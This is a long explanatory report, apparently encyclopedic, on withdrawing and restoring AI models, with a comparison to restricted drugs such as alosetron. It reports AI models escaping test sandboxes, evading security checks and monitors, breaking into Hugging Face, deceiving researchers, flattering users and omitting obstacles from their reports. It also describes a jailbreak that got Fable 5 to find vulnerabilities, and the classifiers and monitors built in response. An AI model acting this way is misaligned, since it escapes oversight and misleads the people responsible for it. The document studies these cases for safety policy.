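# Restoring an AI model that was withdrawn for safety reasons

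## What does it mean to withdraw an AI model and bring it back?

Withdrawing an AI model means taking it out of use, for some or all of its users, because its developer or a government judges it unsafe. Reinstatement is the later decision to let people use it again, with or without changes. Most of the best-known models, including those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on computers under the developer's control. Customers reach them over the internet through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). Withdrawal is therefore technically easy, because the developer can stop accepting requests.

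Deciding whether to bring a model back is harder than withdrawing it, and the early withdrawals offer little guidance. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) mentions two: Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it. In 2026, models are built into a great deal of other software, and some are good enough at finding security flaws that defenders could want a withdrawn one back during a wave of cyberattacks.

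A rollback replaces a faulty version of a model with an earlier one, so the service carries on. A restricted return reinstates a model only for named users or uses, under added conditions. Holding back a model before its first release differs from withdrawing it because customers don't lose anything they already use. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records one such case, in which OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over its researchers' safety concerns.

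EU law uses "withdrawal" more narrowly. Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain off the market, while "recall" means getting back or disabling a system that organizations already have. The distinction matters a great deal for a model that people have downloaded, but hardly at all for one on the developer's own computers, since cutting off access does both.

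### The model and the system around it

People say "the model" when they mean a product with several parts. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed hundreds of papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no settled line between the two terms. They propose that the model is the trained parameters, usually called weights (the numbers that training adjusts), together with the architecture needed to run them. The system is one or more models plus an interface, the configuration that connects them, and any other components. A developer's standing instructions to the model belong to the system. Filters are a borderline case, because some are trained too. Sun and colleagues note that companies often sell the whole system as a "model".

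When deciding whether to bring a model back, it helps to consider its weights, safeguards and access rules separately. Safeguards include refusals, filters and monitoring. Access rules are technically safeguards too, but they govern who may use the model and what it may reach, rather than what it will answer. The categories overlap somewhat, since training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights. Still, one set of weights can support very different products. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products that share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity.

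The developer can change any of these parts when it brings a model back. It can retrain the weights, or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic described adding a classifier as the fix when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, about two and a half weeks after it was withdrawn. The developer can also leave the weights and classifiers alone and change only what the model can access. *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (Newsradio 600 KOGO, October 2026) reported that Anthropic was restricting internet access in its internal evaluations after models had targeted government websites. A product can therefore return under its old name with either the same weights or new ones, and a user could not easily tell which.

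Repairs can also address the wrong part of a system. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting and processing the personal data used in training. The service resumed after OpenAI added transparency and user-rights mechanisms. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI never publicly clarified whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training. The known changes were to the service, though part of the objection concerned the model's weights. They also describe a reverse case, in which a Shanghai court in 2025 convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. The court found the fault in the app's instructions and safety settings, so retraining the underlying model would probably not have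 fixed the problem.

None of this works for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, states that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released. A corrected version protects only those who choose to install it, and users can remove the safety training with a small number of harmful examples. If the developer later judges the model unacceptable, it may take down its own download link, but existing copies stay available unless others act, such as the platforms that host them. Reinstating the model would then change little. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposals for this reason.

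### Four reasons for withdrawal, and what each asks of a repair

The most familiar reason for withdrawing a model is that misusers can jailbreak it, which means prompting it so that its safeguards fail. Some jailbreaks unlock one narrow behavior, while "universal" ones unlock a whole class of harmful behaviors. A repair has to block the reported technique and then hold up under red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, including with variants of the original attack. In one hypothetical scenario in *Deployment corrections*, attackers use a leaked model to devise prompts that defeat the filters on a stronger, closed model. The company withdraws its closed model, obtains the leaked one, trains its detection systems against it, tests the result and restores service.

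Such a repair cannot end jailbreaks. Anthropic concedes that making any model fully robust to them is probably impossible. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. That figure is a year old and defenses were already improving then, but nobody has brought it to zero. Restoring a model therefore always means accepting some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the repair and all the safeguards. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both matter here. A jailbreak that yields only what weaker models already provide is a much weaker reason to keep a model withdrawn than one that gives an attacker something new.

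A second reason to withdraw a model is that it did something nobody authorized. This is a form of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions its developers and users did not sanction. In July 2026, by Ortutay's account, an OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, while running with reduced guardrails in what should have been an isolated test environment. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing. These incidents show the kind of fault a withdrawal might have to address, though they were not themselves product withdrawals. A filter for malicious requests is of limited use against such a fault, because the person making the request may be innocent.

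What counts as a repair depends on the cause, which is disputed. Industry critics attribute many of these incidents to security lapses at the companies. If those lapses are the only cause, better isolation would fix the problem. If training has left the model inclined to reach its goals by any available means, isolation limits the damage but leaves the inclination in the weights. For a full repair, the company would then have to find the root cause and show that retraining had removed it. Rolling back to an earlier version is not a safe shortcut, because that version may have the same fault. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power. The company shuts it down and refuses to substitute an older model until it has checked whether that model could do the same.

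Sometimes the developer or its users discover that a model can do something dangerous that testing before release missed, even though nothing has malfunctioned. New tools and agent software can also add abilities months after release. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the hourly limit on requests, which makes automated agents practical for the first time. Some users then use them for political destabilization and the theft of trade secrets. The company restores the earlier limit for everyone except a few safety-critical customers, and lifts it months later.

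Removing the ability altogether is often unattractive, because the skill an attacker would use to find a software flaw also helps the owner find it. The realistic choice is to strengthen the safeguards or narrow the use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) says that if a model has operated beyond what its safeguards were built for and losses have followed, the operator must halt it, audit everything it did in that period and repair the harm. Use may resume only after the operator has validated the safeguards against the capability the model has actually shown. This last requirement is the most useful, because it rules out testing the new safeguards against the developer's original, mistaken estimate.

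The remaining reason is a legal order. An order may rest on any of the faults above or on something else, such as data protection in the Italian case. Article 79 of the AI Act, quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), requires national authorities to order corrective action, withdrawal or recall, normally within 15 working days, when they find that an AI system presents a risk. The repair then has to satisfy the authority as well as fix the fault, and doing one does not guarantee the other. An order can also have effects beyond the fault. The US export controls behind the Fable 5 withdrawal covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. An authority can also lift an order while the fault remains, which is easier because the law covers resuming use in much less detail than stopping it.

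### Why a return is not a second first release

When testers assess a withdrawn model for return, they already know of at least one fault, whereas before a first release they look for faults that may not exist. This makes part of the work easier, because they can rerun the failure and see whether it recurs. But the original testing missed something, and patching the known failure does not fix whatever caused the testing to miss it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes treating permission to operate as a continuing state, which an authority can suspend after a serious incident or when the supporting evidence proves inaccurate or incomplete. If that view is right, a developer seeking reinstatement cannot simply resubmit the old test results with one more test added, because some of those results are now in doubt.

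People have also come to depend on the product. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that removing an AI system rarely restores the conditions that existed before it, because workflows are still organized the way the system shaped them and staff may have lost the skills it replaced. The evidence is uneven. Frimpong acknowledges that the after-effects of one of the paper's two cases, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, are undocumented. The other case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is well documented, with about 26,000 families wrongly accused of fraud, but it shows harm outlasting a system rather than users struggling without one. The claim about lost skills draws mostly on older research into automation. It is plausible for AI models, and more so the longer a model has been in use.

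A developer considering whether to bring a model back has usually already approved it once, and a government that ordered the withdrawal has put its own judgment on record. The developer therefore has a motive to describe the fault as minor, while the government has a motive to insist on a visible concession before it allows the model back, whether or not the concession makes anyone safer. Frimpong lists blame avoidance among the reasons organizations fail to learn from systems they have withdrawn. This can distort a decision even when everyone is honest, if each side finds its own earlier reasoning persuasive.

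O'Brien and colleagues saw early on that these differences call for a separate decision. Their 2023 paper borrows from incident response in cybersecurity and describes four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of it concerns how to restrict a model, from blocking single users to complete shutdown, but the recovery stage includes a process for authorizing redeployment. They recommend extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors and red teams, and an "extremely high bar" where a model has proved capable of catastrophic failure. If no adequate fix exists, they say the developer should consider retiring the model. Their list of options also includes a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it.

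The proposal does not specify the details that matter most for restoring a model: who should hold the authority, which tests the model must pass, and whether an emergency could lower that standard. In the one scenario where a fully withdrawn model comes back, the company runs the tests and restores the service itself, and it "may" seek outside certification.

### Three pressures that all go by the name of emergency

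The strongest argument for a quick return is a threat that the withdrawn model could help counter. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so it could be dangerous in the wrong hands but also useful to defenders during an attack. The argument depends on the model doing the job markedly better than any other model or method that could be used while it is withdrawn. Even then, it supports giving access to defenders, not to the general public. Mythos 5 was restored first to a set of US organizations.

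O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries, losing access to a model could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. In their scenarios, customers such as emergency services and energy companies keep access. To prevent this kind of harm, a substitute only has to keep the hospital or power company running, even if it doesn't match the withdrawn model. An older model, ordinary software or human staff might be enough. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree on such fallbacks in advance. If they haven't, the danger to users is real, but it comes partly from poor preparation.

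The third pressure is commercial and political. Withdrawing a model loses revenue, sends customers to competitors and can lead to a public dispute with a government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that the return of Fable 5 settled the company and the administration into "a fragile truce". These consequences can be serious enough to determine what a company decides, but they have no bearing on whether the model is safe.

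In practice, the three pressures often occur together. A company that is losing money may truthfully say that a hospital is among its customers, and a government that wants a tool for its own agencies can cite real attacks. Checking who would get access helps to distinguish these pressures, since an attack on the power grid does not justify reopening a consumer app. Developers can also reduce some of the commercial pressure in advance. Service contracts often promise a minimum uptime, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to include exceptions for extreme cases so that penalties do not push them into redeploying a dangerous model.

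## How have withdrawn AI models been restored so far?

The best-documented return is of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026. A government forced the withdrawal, government testers examined the repair, and Anthropic explained its side at length. OpenAI has also described two internal cases, one in which it stopped a model and another in which it stopped training. In several other cases that look like returns, a different model replaced the withdrawn one, or the model had never been withdrawn for safety reasons.

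### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, day by day

In April 2026 Anthropic shared its first Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its skill at finding software flaws made it too risky to release more widely. On June 9 the company released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only program for defensive cybersecurity. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the program in early June.

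The US directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used export controls, which normally govern the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic shut off both models worldwide in response. Its other models stayed available, so customers who had built on Fable 5 could switch to a weaker one.

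The directive stemmed from a report by researchers at Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, a task its safeguards were supposed to block. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, reported that Amazon itself had warned the government.

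Two weeks of talks followed. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. His letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

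Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if access rules matter more than filters, because the government could review a list of every organization that would get Mythos 5, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Mythos 5's return was restricted, as this report uses the term.

The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 took longer to return in full. On June 30, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organizations and was still negotiating over the remaining domestic and international partners, though CIO Dive described its access as the same as before the ban.

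### What changed before Fable 5 returned

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained on the behavior described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The 99% figure applies only to this known technique and doesn't measure how well the safeguards would work against a new one.

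The repair also made the product somewhat worse, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. Users had complained before the shutdown about Fable 5's unusually wide "safety margin", under which its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably innocent. CIO Dive pointed out that the change could hinder security researchers doing defensive work. A quick return was supposed to matter most to people like these researchers, only a few of whom could get Mythos 5.

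Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reported that they agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful outside support, but it does little to explain why the government found the model unacceptable on June 12 and acceptable on June 30, because the old safeguards reportedly received the same verdict. In a brief public statement, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not describe any test it had passed.

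Anthropic also made promises. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a newsletter from a US nonprofit, Lutnick's letter reportedly recorded the company's agreement to look for and address security risks in the models, to collaborate on future releases and to notify the government of malicious activity. In its own announcement Anthropic offered:

- early government access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
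- quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance for the government to test the new safeguards built in response
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

It also set up a program for outside researchers to report suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Most of the commitments to government concern future models or the wider relationship. Only the classifier and the arrangements for finding and fixing future jailbreaks make Fable 5 itself safer.

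The list doesn't mention nationality, which was the subject of the original directive. The government had barred foreigners from using Fable 5, and 18 days later it allowed foreigners everywhere to use it again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals. The simplest reading is that the department never had a separate concern about foreign customers, and that export controls were the tool it had for stopping a model quickly.

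### Was the flaw serious enough to justify a shutdown?

The government said little in public about its reasons. Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Wingrove and Metz reported that the underlying fear was that people could get around the models' guardrails.

The government could have made a stronger case than it did. Only safeguards keep members of the public who use Fable 5 from accessing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Officials had received a working bypass within three days of release. They could not yet know whether it would unlock anything worse than what Amazon had found, and the model would have stayed open to everyone while they waited to find out.

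Anthropic responded that the bypass was narrow and its results trivial. In its June 12 statement, it said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. In fuller tests, it then found that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. CIO Dive reported that a coalition of leading cybersecurity experts also argued that less powerful models had the same issue.

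This argument is strong for the vulnerabilities in the report, which an attacker could have found with a cheaper model. It is weaker on whether the technique would have worked for harder tasks, because finding easy vulnerabilities doesn't show that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but it has a stake in that conclusion and has not published enough for an outsider to check it.

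Anthropic also objected to the precedent. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything. The argument seems right about consistency, because the government did not withdraw the other models that could do the same things.

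The outcome doesn't fit either side's account very well. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic said, the fix made a popular product more annoying to use while barely making it safer. But a filter aimed mainly at one technique was a small repair if the flaw was serious enough to justify a worldwide shutdown.

Much of the outside criticism was about process. CIO Dive reported industry concern about the administration's "arbitrary approach", and Axios described an ad hoc regulatory environment. Other developers were affected immediately. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 was cleared, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. Critics could also fault Anthropic for a lack of openness, since its customers learned that the model was fixed but not exactly what the government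 had required.

### A proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The June 30 version scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already provide.
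- **Breadth:** how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack. A jailbreak that works on the first try scores high.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique. One already circulating online scores high.

The first two criteria measure what the attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a real-world problem. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already being used to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms their severity.

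Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain, and probably on breadth. It might score higher on ease, since the company's own description suggests that it took little skill. The draft does not explain how to combine such different scores into one rating, or what rating would justify withdrawing a model. It also does not specify who does the scoring, which matters because in June the developer and the government reached opposite conclusions from the same report.

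Capability gain is the most useful of the four and the most likely to change. It depends on what other models can do, so a jailbreak that scores high in June could score low by December without anyone fixing it. This is a reasonable way to measure the risk one product adds, but if every developer uses it, each can point to the others' models as the baseline. The scale also covers only people misusing a model, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's main case, in which the model did things its users hadn't asked for.

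### OpenAI's long-running model

In the spring of 2026, some OpenAI staff were using an unreleased model designed to work on a problem for very long periods without help. The same model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused the model, repaired it and let staff use it again.

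The model caused trouble because it often kept looking for a way past restrictions, where earlier models usually stopped. In one case, a user had told it to share its results only inside the company, but it got out of its test environment and posted them publicly. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems and evaded a security check that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests, which were built for shorter tasks, missed this behavior. Many of the controls checked one action at a time, so an unacceptable sequence could pass if each step looked acceptable.

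OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

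OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unauthorized actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, on July 20, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

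This is the closest so far to a full repair of a misbehaving model. OpenAI identified a contributing cause in the model itself, retrained it, added containment and replayed the original failures. But it gave no counts for the replay, which could not reproduce the original situations exactly. Some of the "low-severity" misses are also a little worrying. In one, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, and only a timeout prevented this. Such misses could be considered low-severity in a restricted internal setting but still be unacceptable in a hospital.

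OpenAI ran the whole process alone, from deciding that the model was unsafe to deciding that it was fixed. Within weeks of the model's return, OpenAI had a worse incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face. It traced the break-in to two models that it was testing for hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Fortune (2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model but had not publicly named it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was the long-running model that OpenAI had just restored. If it was, the repair looks much less successful.

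### The training pause of summer 2026

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of restarting AI work in stages, although the stoppage was not a withdrawal from customers.

OpenAI made the first stop immediately, halting the use of its most advanced models in its research computing clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly introduced a more limited and secure way to run code. It then reviewed each workload (a single job, such as a test or a training run) and decided whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

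OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. By then it had another reason for caution, because on August 7 it had concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in specifically, although in its own account it describes the break-in as one of two developments that added urgency.

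OpenAI's new controls required stronger isolation for any job running model-written code, and it arranged its networks so that one breach should not be enough to reach the internet. Automated systems now monitor models' internal activity, reasoning and actions during training and testing. If they flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

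On August 18, many Astra workloads had yet to move to the more secure environment, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

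The order of these steps is sensible because small runs produced evidence before the largest one restarted, and research that might make the models safer was not left until last. But OpenAI has published better evidence for Astra than for the restarted large run. It built a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident. In the test, a model given very hard tasks could attack surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. For the large run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, OpenAI gave the restart date and said that its new requirements were in place, but published no results.

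### GPT-6.1 Astra was replaced rather than restored

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra in September but did not release its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help. In internal testing, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing The New York Times, says OpenAI held the model back because it did not meet safety standards. Ortutay's timeline lists this as a delay, but the next Astra model that OpenAI released had a different version number.

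GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 alongside the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both were available the same day to developers and to subscribers on several plans. OpenAI had not abandoned the whole 6.1 generation. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published in October, covers a sibling model called GPT-6.1 Terra and includes sections on whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

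Replacing a withdrawn model avoids the hardest question in reinstating it, which is whether the developer has fixed the known fault. The highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety documentation for the new models, present GPT-6.2 Astra as a new product and compare it with the last one OpenAI had released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced and criticized these highlights in a review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning.

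The highlights show no clear improvement in the model's own conduct over GPT-6 Astra, and they make no comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model with the reported faults. OpenAI did claim to have improved the protection around the models, which it called its strongest yet. Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing that equal scores amount to a decline because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much safer than the model OpenAI dropped, but customers can't tell that from a comparison with a different model.

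### GPT-4o and Grok

The 2025 cases involve less dangerous faults. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began rolling back to the previous version three days later. It later acknowledged that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that it had released the update because other tests and user trials looked good. It had no release test for flattery. The rollback worked because the fault was milder in the earlier version, and OpenAI never restored the faulty update.

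OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It did this to simplify its product, so there was no safety fault to repair. Many users protested, and within days paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again. The episode mainly shows how quickly a company can reverse itself when its customers are attached to a model.

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Indonesia was first, on January 10. The company restricted the image tools and gave the governments assurances. The Philippines lifted its block after about a week, Malaysia on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, with a warning that it could block Grok again. These governments were in a weaker position than the US was with Fable 5, because they could block Grok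 only for their own residents. They largely had to rely on the company's promises and on watching what happened next.

### The cases compared

| Case | Reason | Time off | What changed | Who approved the return | Evidence published | Access on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | US order after a jailbreak report | 19 days | New classifier; commitments to the government | Commerce Department | Block rate for one technique; comparison with other models; CAISI's view, as reported by Anthropic | General public worldwide |
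| Mythos 5 | Same order | 14 days until the first approval | Narrower access; technical changes unclear | Commerce Department | Very little specific to Mythos 5 | Selected US organizations first |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Unauthorized actions in internal use | Not disclosed | New tests, retraining, session monitoring, more user control | OpenAI | Description of the replay, without counts | Limited internal use |
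| OpenAI's training pause | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for some training; largest run restarted August 28 | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training | OpenAI | Description of controls; test results for Astra | Internal, one workload at a time |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported deception and unauthorized actions in testing | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra took its place | No return | GPT-6.2 highlights, which use GPT-6 Astra as the comparison | None |
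| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery | Update never returned | Rollback to the earlier version | OpenAI | Account of what its tests had missed | Earlier version for all users |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Product change, not safety | A few days | Nothing in response to a safety fault | OpenAI | None required | Paying subscribers |
| Grok, early 2026 | Sexualized images of real people | About one to three weeks, by country | Limits on image tools | Each national government | Mainly company assurances | Users in each country |

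## How did withdrawn drugs return under restriction?

Mythos 5 returned to selected organizations only in June 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the conditions on its use have prevented any harm. Drug regulators have more experience with such conditions. Since the 1990s they have allowed several dangerous medicines onto the market for limited groups of patients, and researchers have followed some of those patients for years.

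The three main cases, alosetron, thalidomide and natalizumab, came back as the same molecules that had hurt people, but with new rules on who could take them, at what dose and after which checks. The nearest AI equivalent is a model that returns with the same weights but new access rules and monitoring. The comparison is limited because a drug mainly endangers patients, who can consent to the risk, while a model that is good at hacking endangers people other than its users.

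### Why alosetron left the market

In February 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved alosetron, sold as Lotronex, for women with irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) whose main symptom was diarrhea. IBS is a chronic disorder that is mild in most people but disabling in some. Four patients in the drug's trials had developed ischemic colitis, in which reduced blood flow damages the bowel. The FDA described these cases as mild to moderate, and they cleared up when the patients stopped taking the drug.

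Some cases were much worse once the drug was on general sale. *Lotronex and the FDA* (Horton, 2001), a commentary in The Lancet, reported eight more cases of colitis by June 2000 and seven of serious complications from constipation, three of which needed surgery. The FDA responded with a leaflet telling women to stop taking the drug if their abdominal discomfort increased. Some FDA scientists objected that this was impractical, since abdominal pain is a main symptom of IBS and patients could not be expected to recognize it as a warning.

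By November 2000, FDA had reports of 49 cases of colitis, 21 of serious constipation and five deaths among patients taking Lotronex (FDA, 2000). Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug center, wrote in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000) that the agency had offered the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, a restricted distribution program that would have kept the drug available to severely affected patients. FDA did not order a ban, but the company chose to withdraw the drug on November 28.

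The sociologists Davis and Abraham later obtained internal FDA documents about the case. According to a blog post summarizing their study, *The "Emergent Patient-Industry Complex" and Regulatory Capture* (2011), the FDA offered terms close to those under which the drug eventually returned, but the company argued that it could not make enough money on them. If so, severely ill patients lost the drug for two years largely for commercial reasons.

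### What was known when alosetron came back

FDA approved the return of Lotronex on June 7, 2002. BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002) called this the first time the agency had let a product back after a safety withdrawal. By then, much more was known about the drug's harms, partly because reports had kept arriving after sales stopped. FDA (2002) counted 84 cases of colitis, which led to 11 operations and two deaths, and 113 cases of serious constipation, which led to 34 operations and two deaths.

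FDA and the company disagreed about each patient's risk of colitis, which case counts alone don't show. *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, which Wolfe and Stolley presented at a hearing in April 2002, sets out the competing estimates. Both worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the drug's return. Stolley had also been a consultant at FDA, where he co-wrote a November 2000 memo arguing for withdrawal.

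| Date | Who made the estimate | Risk of ischemic colitis | Rate per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | FDA medical officer | 1 in 307 over 12 weeks | 14.7 |
| January 2000 | Company, on the drug's label | 1 in 700, no period given | Not given |
| March 2000 | FDA epidemiologists | 1 in 218 over three months | 18.3 |
| December 2001 | Company | 1 in 700 | 5.6 |
| March 2002 | FDA epidemiologists | 1 in 182 over 24 weeks | 16.9 |

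FDA based its last estimate on a single large trial in which investigators checked carefully for colitis. There were ten cases among 1,819 women on alosetron and none among 899 on older treatments. The company pooled 86 studies, including some in which patients received only one dose. This would tend to make the drug look safer, so FDA's estimate was probably more accurate. The agency therefore let the drug back on the market with a risk estimate no lower than the one its reviewer had made before the first approval.

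The return depended on making the benefit larger for each patient and catching complications earlier. Shen and Soffer, two gastroenterologists at the Cleveland Clinic, described the new rules for their colleagues:

- **Patients:** only women with severe, diarrhea-predominant IBS lasting more than six months, after other treatments had failed. FDA considered fewer than 5% of IBS cases severe.
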